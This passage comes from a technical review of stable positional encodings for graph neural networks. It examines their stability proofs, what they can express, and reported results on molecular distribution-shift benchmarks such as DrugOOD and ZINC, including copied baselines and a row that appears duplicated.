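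The separate weights cause another problem when a new molecule has an eigenspace of a dimension that never occurred in training. Huang and colleagues gave such eigenspaces untrained weights when they used BasisNet as a baseline. If BasisNet does badly on new molecules, the untrained weights may be partly responsible, so its results are a poor test of the effect of instability alone.

### PEG: stable but blind to eigenvalues

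PEG, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the first p eigenvectors to give each node a position, with one coordinate from each eigenvector. It keeps these positions separate from the ordinary atom features. In the implementation that Huang and colleagues tested, positions affect the network only through the distance between two bonded nodes, which scales the features of their bond.

Rotating or reflecting all the positions together doesn't change the distances between them. In the example, matrix A puts its two nodes at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and matrix B puts them at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The distance between the nodes is 1.41 in both cases.

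PEG's stability guarantee depends only on the gap between eigenvalues p and p + 1, because rotating the first p eigenvectors among themselves does no harm. On a social network from the streaming site Twitch, this gap was mostly more than ten times the smallest gap among the eigenvalues that less stable methods depend on. Wang and colleagues tested PEG on predicting missing links in eight real-world networks. Its advantage over most other methods grew when they trained on networks from one domain and tested on another. This is some evidence that stability helps under distribution shift, although PEG's other differences from those methods may also have contributed.

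The drawback is that PEG treats all p eigenvectors alike, even though those with small eigenvalues vary slowly across the molecule and those with large eigenvalues can change sharply from atom to atom. When p equals the number of atoms, the positions are perpendicular unit vectors, so every pair of atoms in every molecule is √2 apart and the distances carry no information. Huang and colleagues found that PEG with all eigenvectors performed slightly worse on ZINC than no encoding.

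### SPE: a soft partition

SPE, by Huang and colleagues, uses the eigenvalues but avoids sorting eigenvectors into separate compartments. Its formula is

SPE(V, λ) = ρ( V diag(φ₁(λ)) Vᵀ, …, V diag(φₘ(λ)) Vᵀ ).

The columns of V are the first d eigenvectors, and λ lists their eigenvalues. Each function φ turns the list of eigenvalues into a list of weights, one per eigenvector, and diag puts the weights on the diagonal of a matrix. The entry of V diag(φ(λ)) Vᵀ for atoms i and j is a sum with one term per eigenvector, and each term is the eigenvector's weight times its value at i times its value at j. The network ρ turns the m resulting matrices into an encoding for each atom.

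PEG and BasisNet correspond roughly to opposite extremes of how SPE can weight eigenvectors. Equal weights give VVᵀ, which ignores the eigenvalues much as PEG does. A weight of 1 for one eigenvalue and 0 for all others gives the separate matrix that BasisNet uses for that eigenvalue. SPE learns weights between these extremes, and they must vary continuously with the eigenvalues.

The 2×2 example shows why this works. Suppose φ gives weight a to the eigenvalue 1 + e and weight b to 1 − e. For A, the weighted matrix is [[a, 0], [0, b]]. For B, it has (a + b)/2 on the diagonal and (a − b)/2 elsewhere. The Frobenius distance between these two weighted matrices is |a − b|. If φ has Lipschitz constant K, then |a − b| is at most 2Ke, which is K times the distance between A and B. With hard weights a = 1 and b = 0, the distance between the weighted matrices is 1 however small e is.

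To state the general theorem, let D be the distance between two Laplacians under the best matching of nodes. Suppose that ρ has Lipschitz constant J, that each φ has Lipschitz constant K, and that each list of weights has norm at most M. All these networks must also be permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. Then the encoding changes by at most

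(α₁ + α₂) · d^(5/4) · √D + (α₂ · d/γ + α₃) · D,

where α₁ = 2JmK, α₂ = 4√2 · JmM, α₃ = JmK, and γ is the gap between eigenvalues d and d + 1. If the encoding uses all the eigenvectors, γ is infinite and the term containing it disappears.

### How the proof works

Since ρ magnifies changes by at most a factor of J, it is enough to bound the change in each weighted matrix. Part of that change comes from the eigenvalues, which move by at most D in total, so the weights move by at most KD. The rest comes from the eigenvectors, and for this part the weights can be treated as fixed.

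Huang and colleagues choose a threshold δ and go through the eigenvalues in order, starting a new group whenever the gap to the previous one is at least δ. They then treat all eigenvalues within a group as equal. This shifts each eigenvalue by less than δ times the size of its group, and the total error in the weighted matrices is at most 2K · d^(3/2) · δ.

φ gives equal eigenvalues equal weights because it is permutation equivariant. Each group therefore contributes one weight times the matrix VVᵀ for the whole group, which doesn't change when the eigenvectors rotate within the group. The subspace they span can still tilt, but the gaps at the group's edges are at least δ, so the Davis–Kahan theorem limits the tilt to a multiple of D/δ. Summed over at most d groups, this error is at most 4√2 · M · d · D/δ.

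The total for one weighted matrix is therefore at most

2K · d^(3/2) · δ + 4√2 · M · d · D/δ + K · D.

A large threshold δ makes the first term large because it groups dissimilar eigenvalues, while a small one makes the second term large because it leaves narrow gaps between groups. Choosing δ = √D / d^(1/4) makes both terms proportional to d^(5/4) · √D, which is where the square root comes from. For example, with D = 0.01 and d = 16, two neighbouring eigenvalues share a group if they are less than 0.05 apart. If γ is smaller than this δ, the threshold has to be γ instead, which adds the term with d/γ, because a group can't extend past the last eigenvector in use.

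The square root seems to be a product of this proof more than a property of SPE. Suppose that the encoding uses all the eigenvectors and that φ computes each weight from one eigenvalue alone. Let the first Laplacian have eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, and the second have wⱼ and μⱼ, with the nodes already matched. The squared distance between the Laplacians is the sum, over all pairs i and j, of

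(λᵢ − μⱼ)² · (uᵢ · wⱼ)².

After weighting, the squared change in the matrix is the sum of (φ(λᵢ) − φ(μⱼ))² · (uᵢ · wⱼ)². Each term is at most K² times the corresponding term before weighting, so the weighted matrix changes by at most K times as much as the Laplacian. This bound contains no square root or eigengap and does not depend on the number of atoms.

Propane and cyclopropane are 0.82 apart. With J, K, M and m all equal to 1 and all three eigenvectors in use, the general theorem bounds the change in the encoding at about 28, while the direct calculation bounds it at 0.82. The shift bound in the previous section uses the constants from the general theorem, so it is also much looser than necessary in this case.

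### The cut after d eigenvectors

Using only the first d eigenvectors brings back a hard cutoff between eigenvector d, which is kept, and eigenvector d + 1, which is dropped. If their eigenvalues are close, a slight edit to the molecule can swap their order and change which one is kept.

In the ring of six, stopping after three eigenvectors is safe because the cut falls between the eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5. Stopping after two splits the pair of eigenvectors at 0.5. The software then keeps an arbitrary vector from the plane they span, γ is zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Huang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the eigenvalues on either side of the cut are distinct in every graph. This is a demanding condition when one value of d is used for a whole dataset. The 64% of ZINC molecules with repeated eigenvalues don't all violate it, since the repeated eigenvalues may not be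 at the cut, but a single violation invalidates a guarantee for the whole dataset.

Distinct eigenvalues may still be too close for the bound to be useful. For example, a molecule with d = 8 and γ = 0.001 has d/γ = 8,000. A bound on the shift gap must cover the worst molecule in either distribution, including molecules the chemist hasn't seen yet.

A smaller restriction is that the proof drops the eigenvector for eigenvalue 0 and assumes that it is the same for every graph of a given size. This holds for the plain Laplacian, but in the normalised Laplacian that Huang and colleagues define, the eigenvector depends on how many neighbours each atom has. Keeping this eigenvector among the d eigenvectors avoids the problem.

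For small molecules, the simplest way to avoid the cut is to use every eigenvector. Another option, suggested by the direct calculation, is to use all eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a fixed value and let their weights fall continuously to zero as the eigenvalues approach that value. The number of eigenvectors would then vary between molecules, but the bound would contain no eigengap.

### PEARL: encodings without eigenvectors

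Computing all the eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, which is practical for a drug molecule but not for a large social network. *Learning Efficient Positional Encodings with Graph Neural Networks* (Kanatsoulis, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) introduces PEARL, which generates the encodings by message passing, without computing eigenvectors.

PEARL first removes the atom and bond labels. It then runs a GNN several times, each time giving the nodes different starting numbers that break the symmetry between them, and pools the outputs. B-PEARL does one run per node, starting that node at 1 and all others at 0, and adds up the outputs. R-PEARL draws random starting numbers and averages over the runs. Kanatsoulis and colleagues report that 10 to 100 random runs are usually enough, and the number needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

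The ring of six and the two rings of three show how this helps. Put a 1 on one node and give every node the number of one-step and two-step walks that reach it from there. In a ring of three, all three nodes get 2. In the ring of six, the starting node gets 2 and the four nodes within two steps get 1 each. Repeat this from all six starting nodes, then square each node's counts and add them up. The total is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 for every node in a ring of three and 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 for every node in the ring of six. Without the squaring, both totals would be 6 and the graphs would look identical. Random starting numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 give the same 12 and 8 on average.

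PEARL is closely related to SPE. One round of message passing multiplies the nodes' numbers by a matrix such as the Laplacian, and k rounds multiply them by its kth power. That power has the same eigenvectors, with each eigenvalue raised to the power k. A weighted sum of the rounds' outputs therefore multiplies the original numbers by V diag(h(λ)) Vᵀ, where h is a polynomial. Kanatsoulis and colleagues prove that B-PEARL and SPE are equivalent when SPE computes each weight from a single eigenvalue using an analytic function, one that a power series can represent.

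Their stability theorem says that if a perturbation changes the graph's matrix by at most ε, the averaged encoding changes by at most

(1 + 8√N) · T · ε,

plus terms of order ε², for a graph with N nodes and a GNN with T layers. For three layers, the factor in front of ε is 123 for a molecule with 25 atoms and 243 for one with 100. It contains no eigengap, since PEARL never cuts off the list of eigenvectors, but it does grow with the square root of the graph's size.

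However, the printed bound omits C, the Lipschitz constant that the theorem assumes for the polynomials h. The bound has to depend on C, because adding ε to every eigenvalue leaves the eigenvectors unchanged but can change the output of a single linear layer by about Cε. If the polynomial is steep enough, this change exceeds the stated bound.

Kanatsoulis and colleagues argue that SPE's bound grows linearly with graph size and that PEARL's slower growth probably explains B-PEARL's small advantage over SPE on the *DrugOOD* split that separates molecules by size. This explanation is doubtful because, given the equivalence, both theorems can apply to the same function, so the difference between the bounds may come only from the proofs. The theorems also use different norms to measure perturbations. In addition, PEARL's bound is for an average over runs, whereas B-PEARL sums its N runs, which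 multiplies the bound by N.

They also suggest dividing the encodings by T√N to improve the bound. As with rescaling features in the previous section, this gains nothing if the next layer becomes more sensitive to compensate.

### What the methods can express

A stable encoding is of little use if it discards information the chemist needs, so the table compares the functions each method can represent, given large enough networks, and the sizes of rings it can provably count. Ordinary message passing can't count rings of any of these sizes.

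| Method | Functions it can represent | Rings it can count | Stability guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignNet | Continuous functions that ignore sign flips | No proof | None |
| BasisNet | Continuous functions that ignore the choice of basis | 3 to 5 | None |
| PEG | At most those that ignore any rotation of the eigenvectors in use | No proof | Depends on the gap at the cut |
| SPE | Same as BasisNet | 3 to 5 | Depends on the gap at the cut, if there is one |
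| PEARL | Same as BasisNet | 3 to 7 | No gap, but requires smooth polynomials |

This comparison leaves out a trade-off between stability and expressive power in SPE and PEARL, whose proofs of the two properties use different settings of the same network. To imitate BasisNet, SPE has to give weight 1 to one eigenvalue and weight 0 to the next. If the two are 0.01 apart, φ needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 100. The universality proof by Huang and colleagues uses a φ whose Lipschitz constant, K, is 1 divided by the smallest eigengap. Because K multiplies terms in the stability bound, the bound again depends on small eigengaps, a dependence that the stability theorem had removed.

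The same applies to PEARL. Its universality proof uses polynomials that equal 1 at one eigenvalue and 0 at all the others, and these are steep when eigenvalues are close. Its proof for counting rings uses activation functions such as squaring, while its stability theorem assumes activations with Lipschitz constant 1.

Full universality is impractical. Lim and colleagues note that the fully universal version of BasisNet needs arrays with about n^n entries for n nodes. A molecule with 20 atoms would need about 10^26 entries. The version people use works with ordinary matrices.

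Counting rings is a more realistic requirement for chemistry, and it may not need such steep functions. The example that gave 12 and 8 used only walks of one and two steps. Huang and colleagues use a more difficult method in their proof for SPE, approximating BasisNet's hard weights and rounding the result to a whole number. As written, the proof requires a continuous function to approximate a hard rule closely at every possible set of eigenvalues, which is impossible where the rule jumps. Restricting the proof to molecules up to a fixed size repairs it, because they have only finitely many sets of eigenvalues, but it then again needs a steep φ when the gaps between eigenvalues are small.

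The proof for SPE also covers only rings of up to five nodes, which excludes benzene's ring of six. But in experiments on random graphs, SPE counted rings of three to six much more accurately than SignNet. Kanatsoulis and colleagues tested PEARL on 150 graphs in ten classes, built so that every node has four neighbours and ordinary message passing can do no better than guess the class. PEARL's encodings separated all ten classes perfectly, even with random, untrained weights.

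However, expressive power does not guarantee accuracy. In *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice*, Stoll, Müller and Morris (2025) compared SPE with three other encodings and with no encoding, using the same graph transformer on six tasks. They proved that SPE is at least as expressive as the other three, but it had the worst average rank, 4.00, against 3.50 for no encoding. RRWP, which records the probability that a random walk gets from one node to another in a given number of steps, had the best average rank, 2.33. These probabilities also vary smoothly with a graph's connections, so RRWP avoids the eigenvector problem too.

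Three of the six tasks used test graphs up to 16 times larger than the training graphs. Models with SPE did worse than models with no encoding on all three, although two of the differences were within the variation between training runs. On the third, calculating the maximum flow through a network, the average error was 1.98 with SPE, 1.73 with no encoding and 1.45 with RRWP.

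## Do stable encodings predict better on unfamiliar molecules?

On *DrugOOD*, positional encodings with a stability guarantee beat those without one when the test molecules have new scaffolds or unfamiliar sizes. But the stable encodings barely beat a network with no positional encoding. Almost all of the evidence comes from one set of experiments by Huang and colleagues. Later papers copied the scores from those experiments into their own tables.

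### The task and its three splits

The model takes a molecule as input and predicts whether it is active, with no information about the protein. Ji and colleagues call this ligand-based affinity prediction and note that people usually do it for one protein at a time. *DrugOOD* pools many proteins, with 677 in the companion datasets that include protein information. When a molecule has several measurements, Ji and colleagues average them, so each molecule has one label.

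Huang and colleagues report scores close to those Ji and colleagues give for a dataset called core IC50. IC50 is the concentration of a compound that halves the protein's activity. Ji and colleagues take the negative logarithm of each value, so a higher number means stronger binding, and they call a molecule active if its number passes a threshold. The threshold is the dataset's median if that lies between 4 and 6, and 5 otherwise.

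This rule leaves the classes unbalanced. Between 72% and 94% of the molecules in each part of the assay and scaffold splits are active, so a model that predicted "active" for every molecule would be right most of the time. Its AUC would be only 50, the same as guessing, which is a good reason to score these models by AUC.

In each split, about 60% of the molecules go to training and ID testing, 20% to OOD validation and 20% to OOD testing. For the assay split, Ji and colleagues sort assays by number of molecules, so training assays average 110 molecules and OOD test assays about 28. For the size split, they sort molecules by number of atoms, so the model is trained on the largest molecules and OOD-tested on those of the 18 smallest sizes.

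The scaffold split sorts scaffolds by molecular size, so its test set, like that of the size split, consists of small molecules. Similar results on the two splits are therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

"In-distribution" (ID) describes the scaffold data only loosely. The ID test set has molecules from 24,112 scaffolds and the training set covers 6,881, so at least 17,231 of the test scaffolds never occur in training. This is probably because many scaffolds have a single molecule, which can't be in both sets. The plain network of Huang and colleagues scored 96.56 on ID validation but 87.95 on the ID test, while in the other two splits its ID validation and ID test scores are within 0.2 points of each other. The ID test score on scaffolds therefore already includes some of the loss caused by new scaffolds, and the shift gap understates the total loss.

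### The scores

Huang and colleagues attached each encoding to GIN, a standard message-passing network, and gave the models similar numbers of parameters. They used 32 eigenvectors, so for molecules with more than 32 atoms, SPE's guarantee depends on the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the next one. They trained each model five times from different random seeds. Kanatsoulis and colleagues later added the two versions of PEARL and a version of SPE with only 8 eigenvectors. The table shows the AUC on the ID and OOD test sets and the spread of the OOD scores over seeds.

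| Encoding | Assay ID | Assay OOD | Scaffold ID | Scaffold OOD | Size ID | Size OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.89 | 71.68 ± 1.10 | 87.95 | 68.00 ± 0.60 | 93.60 | 66.04 ± 0.70 |
| PEG | 92.57 | 71.98 ± 0.65 | 86.20 | 69.15 ± 0.75 | 92.67 | 66.01 ± 0.10 |
| SignNet | 92.43 | 72.27 ± 0.97 | 86.73 | 66.43 ± 1.06 | 93.20 | 64.03 ± 0.70 |
| BasisNet | 89.42 | 71.66 ± 0.05 | 78.44 | 66.32 ± 5.68 | 85.51 | 60.79 ± 3.19 |
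| SPE | 92.94 | 72.53 ± 0.66 | 88.12 | 69.64 ± 0.49 | 92.67 | 66.02 ± 1.00 |
| SPE, 8 eigenvectors | 92.62 | 71.72 ± 0.71 | 87.88 | 68.72 ± 0.63 | 93.86 | 65.74 ± 2.20 |
| R-PEARL | 92.92 | 72.24 ± 0.30 | 88.01 | 69.20 ± 1.00 | 93.92 | 65.89 ± 1.30 |
| B-PEARL | 90.81 | 71.22 ± 0.42 | 87.56 | 69.51 ± 0.62 | 93.29 | 66.58 ± 0.67 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the unstable methods, SignNet and BasisNet, do much worse than the stable ones on new scaffolds and sizes. This is true of the averages. SPE beats SignNet by 3.2 points on scaffolds, and every stable encoding beats SignNet by at least 1.7 points on size.

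However, they count the network with no encoding among the stable methods. The seven encodings in the table do worse than that network in 10 of 21 comparisons, including six of seven on size. *Sketch-Augmented Features Improve Learning Long-Range Dependencies in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which tests a different kind of extra node feature, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the PEARL results, that many advanced encodings make a plain network worse on *DrugOOD*.

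Both conclusions fit the numbers. On these two splits, an unstable encoding seems to make predictions worse, and a stable one mostly avoids this. That is a weaker finding than "stability improves OOD accuracy", because leaving the encoding out also avoids the problem and takes less time. In the timings by Huang and colleagues, predicting for the whole training set took 4.3 seconds without an encoding and 21.7 seconds with SPE.

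### How much of this is noise?

If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five seeds, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/5). For SPE against no encoding on scaffolds, the standard error is 0.35 and the difference is 1.64, nearly five times as large, so random variation between seeds probably doesn't explain SPE's advantage. On assays, the difference is 0.85 and its standard error is 0.57, which is only weak evidence of a real difference.

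SignNet's deficits against the plain network also look real, at about 2.9 standard errors on scaffolds and 4.5 on size. BasisNet's 1.68-point deficit on scaffolds could be noise, because its scores vary so much between seeds (± 5.68) that the deficit is less than one standard error. Its 5.25-point deficit on size is about 3.6 standard errors.

Seeds capture only one kind of variation, though. Ji and colleagues also trained GIN without a positional encoding, and its OOD scores on core IC50 were 71.98 on assays, 69.54 on scaffolds and 67.48 on size. If both teams used the same dataset, the change of team alone raised the plain network's score by 1.54 points on scaffolds and 1.44 on size. The scaffold gain is nearly as large as SPE's advantage, and the size score of 67.48 is higher than any in the table.

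Training settings may account for the difference. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64 molecules. Ji and colleagues searched over both settings and chose a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 256. The instructions for the public SPE code, *On the Expressivity of Stable Positional Encodings for Graphs*, also list one SPE configuration file for assays and another, with "dropout" in its name, for scaffolds and size. Dropout is a common way to reduce overfitting, and such choices can easily change scores by a couple of points. A fair test would tune the plain network as carefully as the networks that use encodings.

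### Why stability can't explain the gain over no encoding

Even if SPE's 1.64-point gain on scaffolds is real, the theory gives no reason to attribute it to stability. Suppose the GNN has the same Lipschitz constant with and without an encoding. Without an encoding, the bound by Huang and colleagues has only the term for the GNN's direct response to the graph. SPE adds positive terms because its output also changes when the graph changes. The bound is therefore lower without SPE, yet SPE has the smaller measured gap on all three splits.

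The trained networks may have different constants. A network with SPE might rely less on fragile features of the graph and so respond less to edits overall. But in this comparison, an architecture counts as "stable" because of a theorem, not because anyone measured how far each trained model's predictions move when a molecule is edited. SPE could also have won because it gives the network useful information about rings.

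*DrugOOD* is also a weak test of encodings because they hardly help on it even in distribution (ID). SPE changes the ID score by +0.05 on assays, +0.17 on scaffolds and −0.93 on size. Encodings help much more on ZINC, where the task is to predict a property related to solubility. With test molecules from the same distribution as the training molecules, SPE cut the average error from 0.177 to 0.069, and SignNet cut it to 0.085 despite its instability. Testing on ZINC molecules under a scaffold or size shift would be more informative, since the shift could reduce this large benefit.

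### The shift gap points at the wrong model

The scores above give the following shift gaps.

| Encoding | Assay gap | Scaffold gap | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.21 | 19.95 | 27.56 |
| PEG | 20.59 | 17.05 | 26.66 |
| SignNet | 20.16 | 20.30 | 29.17 |
| BasisNet | 17.76 | 12.12 | 24.72 |
| SPE | 20.41 | 18.48 | 26.65 |
| SPE, 8 eigenvectors | 20.90 | 19.16 | 28.12 |
| R-PEARL | 20.68 | 18.81 | 28.03 |
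| B-PEARL | 19.59 | 18.05 | 26.71 |

BasisNet has the smallest gap between ID and OOD scores on all three splits, so choosing a model by its gap would favour BasisNet even though its OOD scores on scaffolds and size are the worst in the comparison. Huang and colleagues write that all the models have comparable ID test scores, but BasisNet's ID score is 9.5 points below the plain network's on scaffolds and 8.1 points below on size.

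BasisNet should arguably be set aside, because its untrained weights for new eigenspace dimensions make it a poor example of instability. Without it, the scaffold gaps agree well with the theory. All five stable encodings have smaller gaps than the plain network, and SignNet has the largest gap. PEG fits the theory particularly well. It is 1.75 points worse than the plain network in distribution and 1.15 points better out of distribution, as expected of a method that gives up information for stability.

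The agreement is weaker on the other splits. On the size split, R-PEARL and the 8-eigenvector version of SPE have larger gaps than the plain network, and on the assay split, SignNet has a smaller gap than SPE. On the scaffold split, SignNet trails the plain network by 1.57 points out of distribution, but it already trails by 1.22 in distribution, so the shift accounts for only 0.35 points.

### The advantage grows with the shift

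Neither paper discusses the pattern that best supports stability in these experiments. If a stable model's error grows more slowly with distance, its advantage should increase as the test molecules become less familiar. Ji and colleagues sort molecules by size, so the OOD validation set lies between the training data and the OOD test set. On the size split, the plain network's score falls from 93.60 on the ID test to 82.76 on OOD validation and 66.04 on the OOD test.

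The next table shows differences in AUC at each stage. For the size split it uses B-PEARL in place of SPE, because SPE's size scores are doubtful.

| Comparison | ID validation | ID test | OOD validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPE minus SignNet, scaffold | 0.84 | 1.39 | 2.22 | 3.21 |
| SPE minus none, scaffold | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 1.64 |
| B-PEARL minus SignNet, size | −0.12 | 0.09 | 2.47 | 2.55 |
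| B-PEARL minus none, size | −0.60 | −0.31 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| SPE minus SignNet, assay | 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.26 |

In the first four rows, the stable encoding's relative position improves at every stage. This is more impressive than it looks, because we would expect differences between models to shrink as they all get closer to guessing. The assay row shows no such trend, but its OOD validation is no easier than its OOD test, so validation isn't an intermediate stage there.

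The pattern is less consistent against the plain network than against SignNet. R-PEARL's difference from the plain network on size goes from −0.46 to +0.32 to −0.67 to −0.15, with no trend. The differences are also small and come from two overlapping splits and a few training runs. To test the pattern properly, someone could divide the test molecules into many groups by distance from the training set and predict in advance that the curves will separate.

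### Why the assay split looks different

On assays, all eight OOD scores lie between 71.22 and 72.53, and SignNet, which is unstable, is second best. Huang and colleagues suggest that the reason is concept shift, which the argument for stability doesn't cover.

The way Ji and colleagues built the labels complicates this explanation. They average all measurements of a molecule, so no molecule has one label in training and another in testing. But two very similar molecules measured against different proteins can get opposite labels. For a model that never sees the protein, the correct answer can then change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, which breaks the assumption that the true function is smooth. In either case, we shouldn't expect stability to help much. The protein is also a hidden variable in the scaffold and size data, though probably to a lesser degree, because those splits don't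 deliberately separate the assays.

In the later published version of *DrugOOD*, Ji and colleagues gave the model the protein along with the molecule. The OOD score on assays was 70.86, no better than the 71.98 they had obtained from the molecule alone. The two results come from different releases of ChEMBL, so the comparison is rough. A network may also be unable to use a protein that was rare or absent in training. Still, the result suggests that something besides the missing protein makes new assays hard. The encodings perform so similarly on this split that there may be no effect of stability to explain.

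### Copied baselines and a duplicated row

Three papers report *DrugOOD* scores for these encodings, but not all of the scores are independent. Kanatsoulis and colleagues report the same average scores as Huang and colleagues for the plain network, PEG, SignNet, BasisNet and SPE, on every split and to two decimal places. Independent training runs wouldn't agree this closely. Kanatsoulis and colleagues add three new rows, so the PEARL results extend the original comparison but don't replicate it.

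The paper reports that B-PEARL improves on BasisNet by 9.5% and on SignNet by 3.8% on the size split. Its improvement over the plain network is 0.54 points, or 0.8%, with a standard error of about 0.43 points. B-PEARL's number of message-passing steps and number of random samples were also tuned, which tends to favour it a little if the copied baselines were not tuned in the same way.

One of the copied rows has a more serious problem: on the size split, SPE and PEG have identical scores on ID validation (92.46 ± 0.35), the ID test (92.67 ± 0.23) and OOD validation (82.12 ± 0.49). Their OOD test scores are 66.02 ± 1.00 and 66.01 ± 0.10. Two different methods would hardly ever match on all six of the identical numbers, so one row is probably a copying error. Kanatsoulis and colleagues repeat the duplicated row, but give the last spread for SPE as 0.49. The instructions for the SPE code include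 the command for the size experiment but no scores to compare against.

It is therefore unclear how well SPE, or possibly PEG, does on unfamiliar sizes. The general conclusion about size still holds, because the row belongs to a stable method either way, and the new rows by Kanatsoulis and colleagues are also close to the plain network. But any claim that PEARL beats SPE on size depends on a result that may belong to a different method.

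*Positional Encoding meets Persistent Homology on Graphs* comes closer to independent evidence. It too copies the baselines, but it also trains new models that add persistent homology to each encoding. Persistent homology records how connected pieces and rings appear as the graph is built up in a chosen order. On scaffolds, the stable encodings again beat the unstable ones by at least two points. With the better of two variants, SPE scored 70.92 and PEG 70.12, compared with 68.03 for SignNet and 67.85 for BasisNet. On assays the order changed, and unstable SignNet had the best score, 73.87. The paper has no results for the size split.

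### Is the effect large?

SPE's 1.64-point advantage on scaffolds means that, out of 1,000 random pairs of an active and an inactive molecule, it puts about 16 more in the right order than the plain network. Both models still get more than 300 wrong. The plain network's shift gap on this split is about 20 points, so SPE recovers roughly 8% of the performance lost to the shift.

Other changes to the model have similar effects. Under the scaffold shift, persistent homology added 0.97 points to PEG, 1.28 to SPE, 1.53 to BasisNet and 1.60 to SignNet. These figures use whichever variant had the better test score, which inflates the gains somewhat. Persistent homology was meant to increase expressive power, and it helped the unstable encodings at least as much as the stable ones. More information about a molecule's structure can apparently improve predictions under this shift as much as a stability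 guarantee does.

SPE compares fairly well with training methods designed for distribution shift. Ji and colleagues tested five of these methods on the ligand-based task. DeepCoral and DANN train the network to produce features with the same distribution in every group of molecules. IRM trains it to produce features on which a single classifier works best for every group, GroupDRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, and Mixup trains on blends of two examples. On core IC50, ordinary training beat all five on assays and scaffolds. On scaffolds, Mixup came closest, scoring 69.29 against 69.54 for ordinary training, and IRM was the worst, at 64.94. On size, IRM fell to 57.00 and DeepCoral to 57.31, about ten points below ordinary training.

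Ji and colleagues suggest that these methods need many examples per group, whereas *DrugOOD* has thousands of scaffolds with a few molecules each. An encoding doesn't use the groups, so it avoids this problem. This may be a practical reason to try SPE on new scaffolds, although the cause of its small gain remains uncertain.

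## What happens when stability is varied and the rest is held fixed?

The *DrugOOD* scores come from architectures that differ in more than their stability, so they can't show the effect of stability alone. A better experiment would be to vary the stability of one architecture and retrain it each time.

Even that test is imperfect, because anything that limits how fast a network's output can change also limits which functions the network can represent. As a result, the more stable version will often fit the training data less well.

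### Adjusting SPE on ZINC

Huang and colleagues ran such an experiment on ZINC, using SPE with 8 eigenvectors, and varied its stability in two ways. First, they set the Lipschitz constant of each small network inside the encoding by dividing every weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplying by a fixed number between layers. For a three-layer network with a target constant of 8, that number is 2. Second, they replaced φ, the function that turns eigenvalues into weights, with a curve made of one to six cubic pieces, treating fewer pieces as more stable.

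Both times, training error fell as stability fell, and the gap between test error and training error grew. This is direct evidence of a trade-off between stability and expressive power within one architecture.

However, the gap between training and test error in this experiment measures overfitting, not the effect of distribution shift, because ZINC's training and test molecules come from the same distribution. A network could overfit less and still lose just as much accuracy on molecules with new scaffolds. Repeating the sweep on *DrugOOD* would test the claim about distribution shift directly.

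Huang and colleagues also conclude that less stable encodings have worse test performance, but this can't be true over the whole range of stability. An encoding with a Lipschitz constant of zero is the same for every molecule, so it should perform about as well as using no encoding, which gives a test error of 0.177. SPE with 8 eigenvectors has a test error of 0.074. Somewhere between those two settings, reducing stability must have lowered test error substantially.

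The adjustments also have problems. Normalising the weights constrains the encoding but not the main network that takes it as input, and that network can become more sensitive to compensate. The number of cubic pieces controls how flexible the curve is, but even a single cubic can be very steep. The experiment also uses the train–test gap as its measure of stability, which assumes the link it is supposed to test. Editing molecules and recording how far the predictions moved would have been more informative.

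### A small gap with a large error

A poor model has the smallest train–test gap on ZINC, as with the shift gaps on *DrugOOD*. Huang and colleagues published most of these figures, and Kanatsoulis and colleagues added those for the two versions of PEARL. All are average absolute errors over four training runs.

| Encoding | Training error | Test error | Train–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 0.177 | 0.026 |
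| SignNet, 8 eigenvectors | 0.042 | 0.103 | 0.060 |
| SignNet, all eigenvectors | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.050 |
| BasisNet, all eigenvectors | 0.068 | 0.156 | 0.099 |
| SPE, 8 eigenvectors | 0.032 | 0.074 | 0.041 |
| SPE, all eigenvectors | 0.033 | 0.069 | 0.036 |
| R-PEARL | 0.037 | 0.070 | 0.033 |
| B-PEARL | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.035 |

(The published gaps don't always equal the difference between the two average errors.)

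The network without an encoding has the smallest gap and the largest test error. It fits the training data too poorly to overfit much. Kanatsoulis and colleagues write that B-PEARL has the best gap of the competing methods, but R-PEARL and the network without an encoding both have smaller gaps. B-PEARL's advantage is its lower test error.

The stable encodings have smaller gaps than SignNet and BasisNet, as the theory would suggest. The two SignNet rows are harder to explain. Using all the eigenvectors exposes SignNet to every small eigengap in the molecule, which should make it less stable. Yet its test error fell from 0.103 to 0.085, a difference of about six standard errors, and its gap shrank slightly. On these molecules, the extra information apparently helped more than the lost stability hurt.

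Huang and colleagues also gave every eigenvector a weight of 1, so that φ ignores the eigenvalues and is perfectly stable. Test error rose from 0.069 to 0.123. They attribute the increase to an "over-stable" operation that loses expressive power.

Too much stability is an incomplete explanation for the loss of accuracy if this version used all the eigenvectors, as the 0.069 version did. In that case, the weighted matrix VVᵀ is the identity matrix for every molecule, and its columns are the initial values that B-PEARL uses. SPE's network ρ passes messages from each column in turn and adds up the results, which is the simplest form of B-PEARL. B-PEARL reached 0.064 with a nine-layer network and tuned settings, so the loss of accuracy may have more to do with the depth and settings of ρ than with too much stability.

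### Graphs from a known source

An experimenter can't choose the size of the shift in a molecular dataset, so Zhu and colleagues generated graphs from graphons instead. A graphon is a function W(x, y) that gives the strength of the connection between any two points x and y between 0 and 1. A graph with n nodes is made by drawing n random points and connecting each pair with the strength W assigns to it. For example, if W is 0.8 when both points lie in the same half of the interval and 0.2 otherwise, every graph from this graphon has two communities, whether it has 100 nodes or 10,000.

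Graphons give the bound mentioned earlier its exact form. Let s₁ and s₂ be the distances from two graphs to their own graphons, and m the distance between the two graphons after relabelling their points. One can get from the first graph to the second by way of the two graphons, so the distances add up. For a network that sees only the positional encodings, the outputs differ by at most

L · P · (s₁ + m + s₂),

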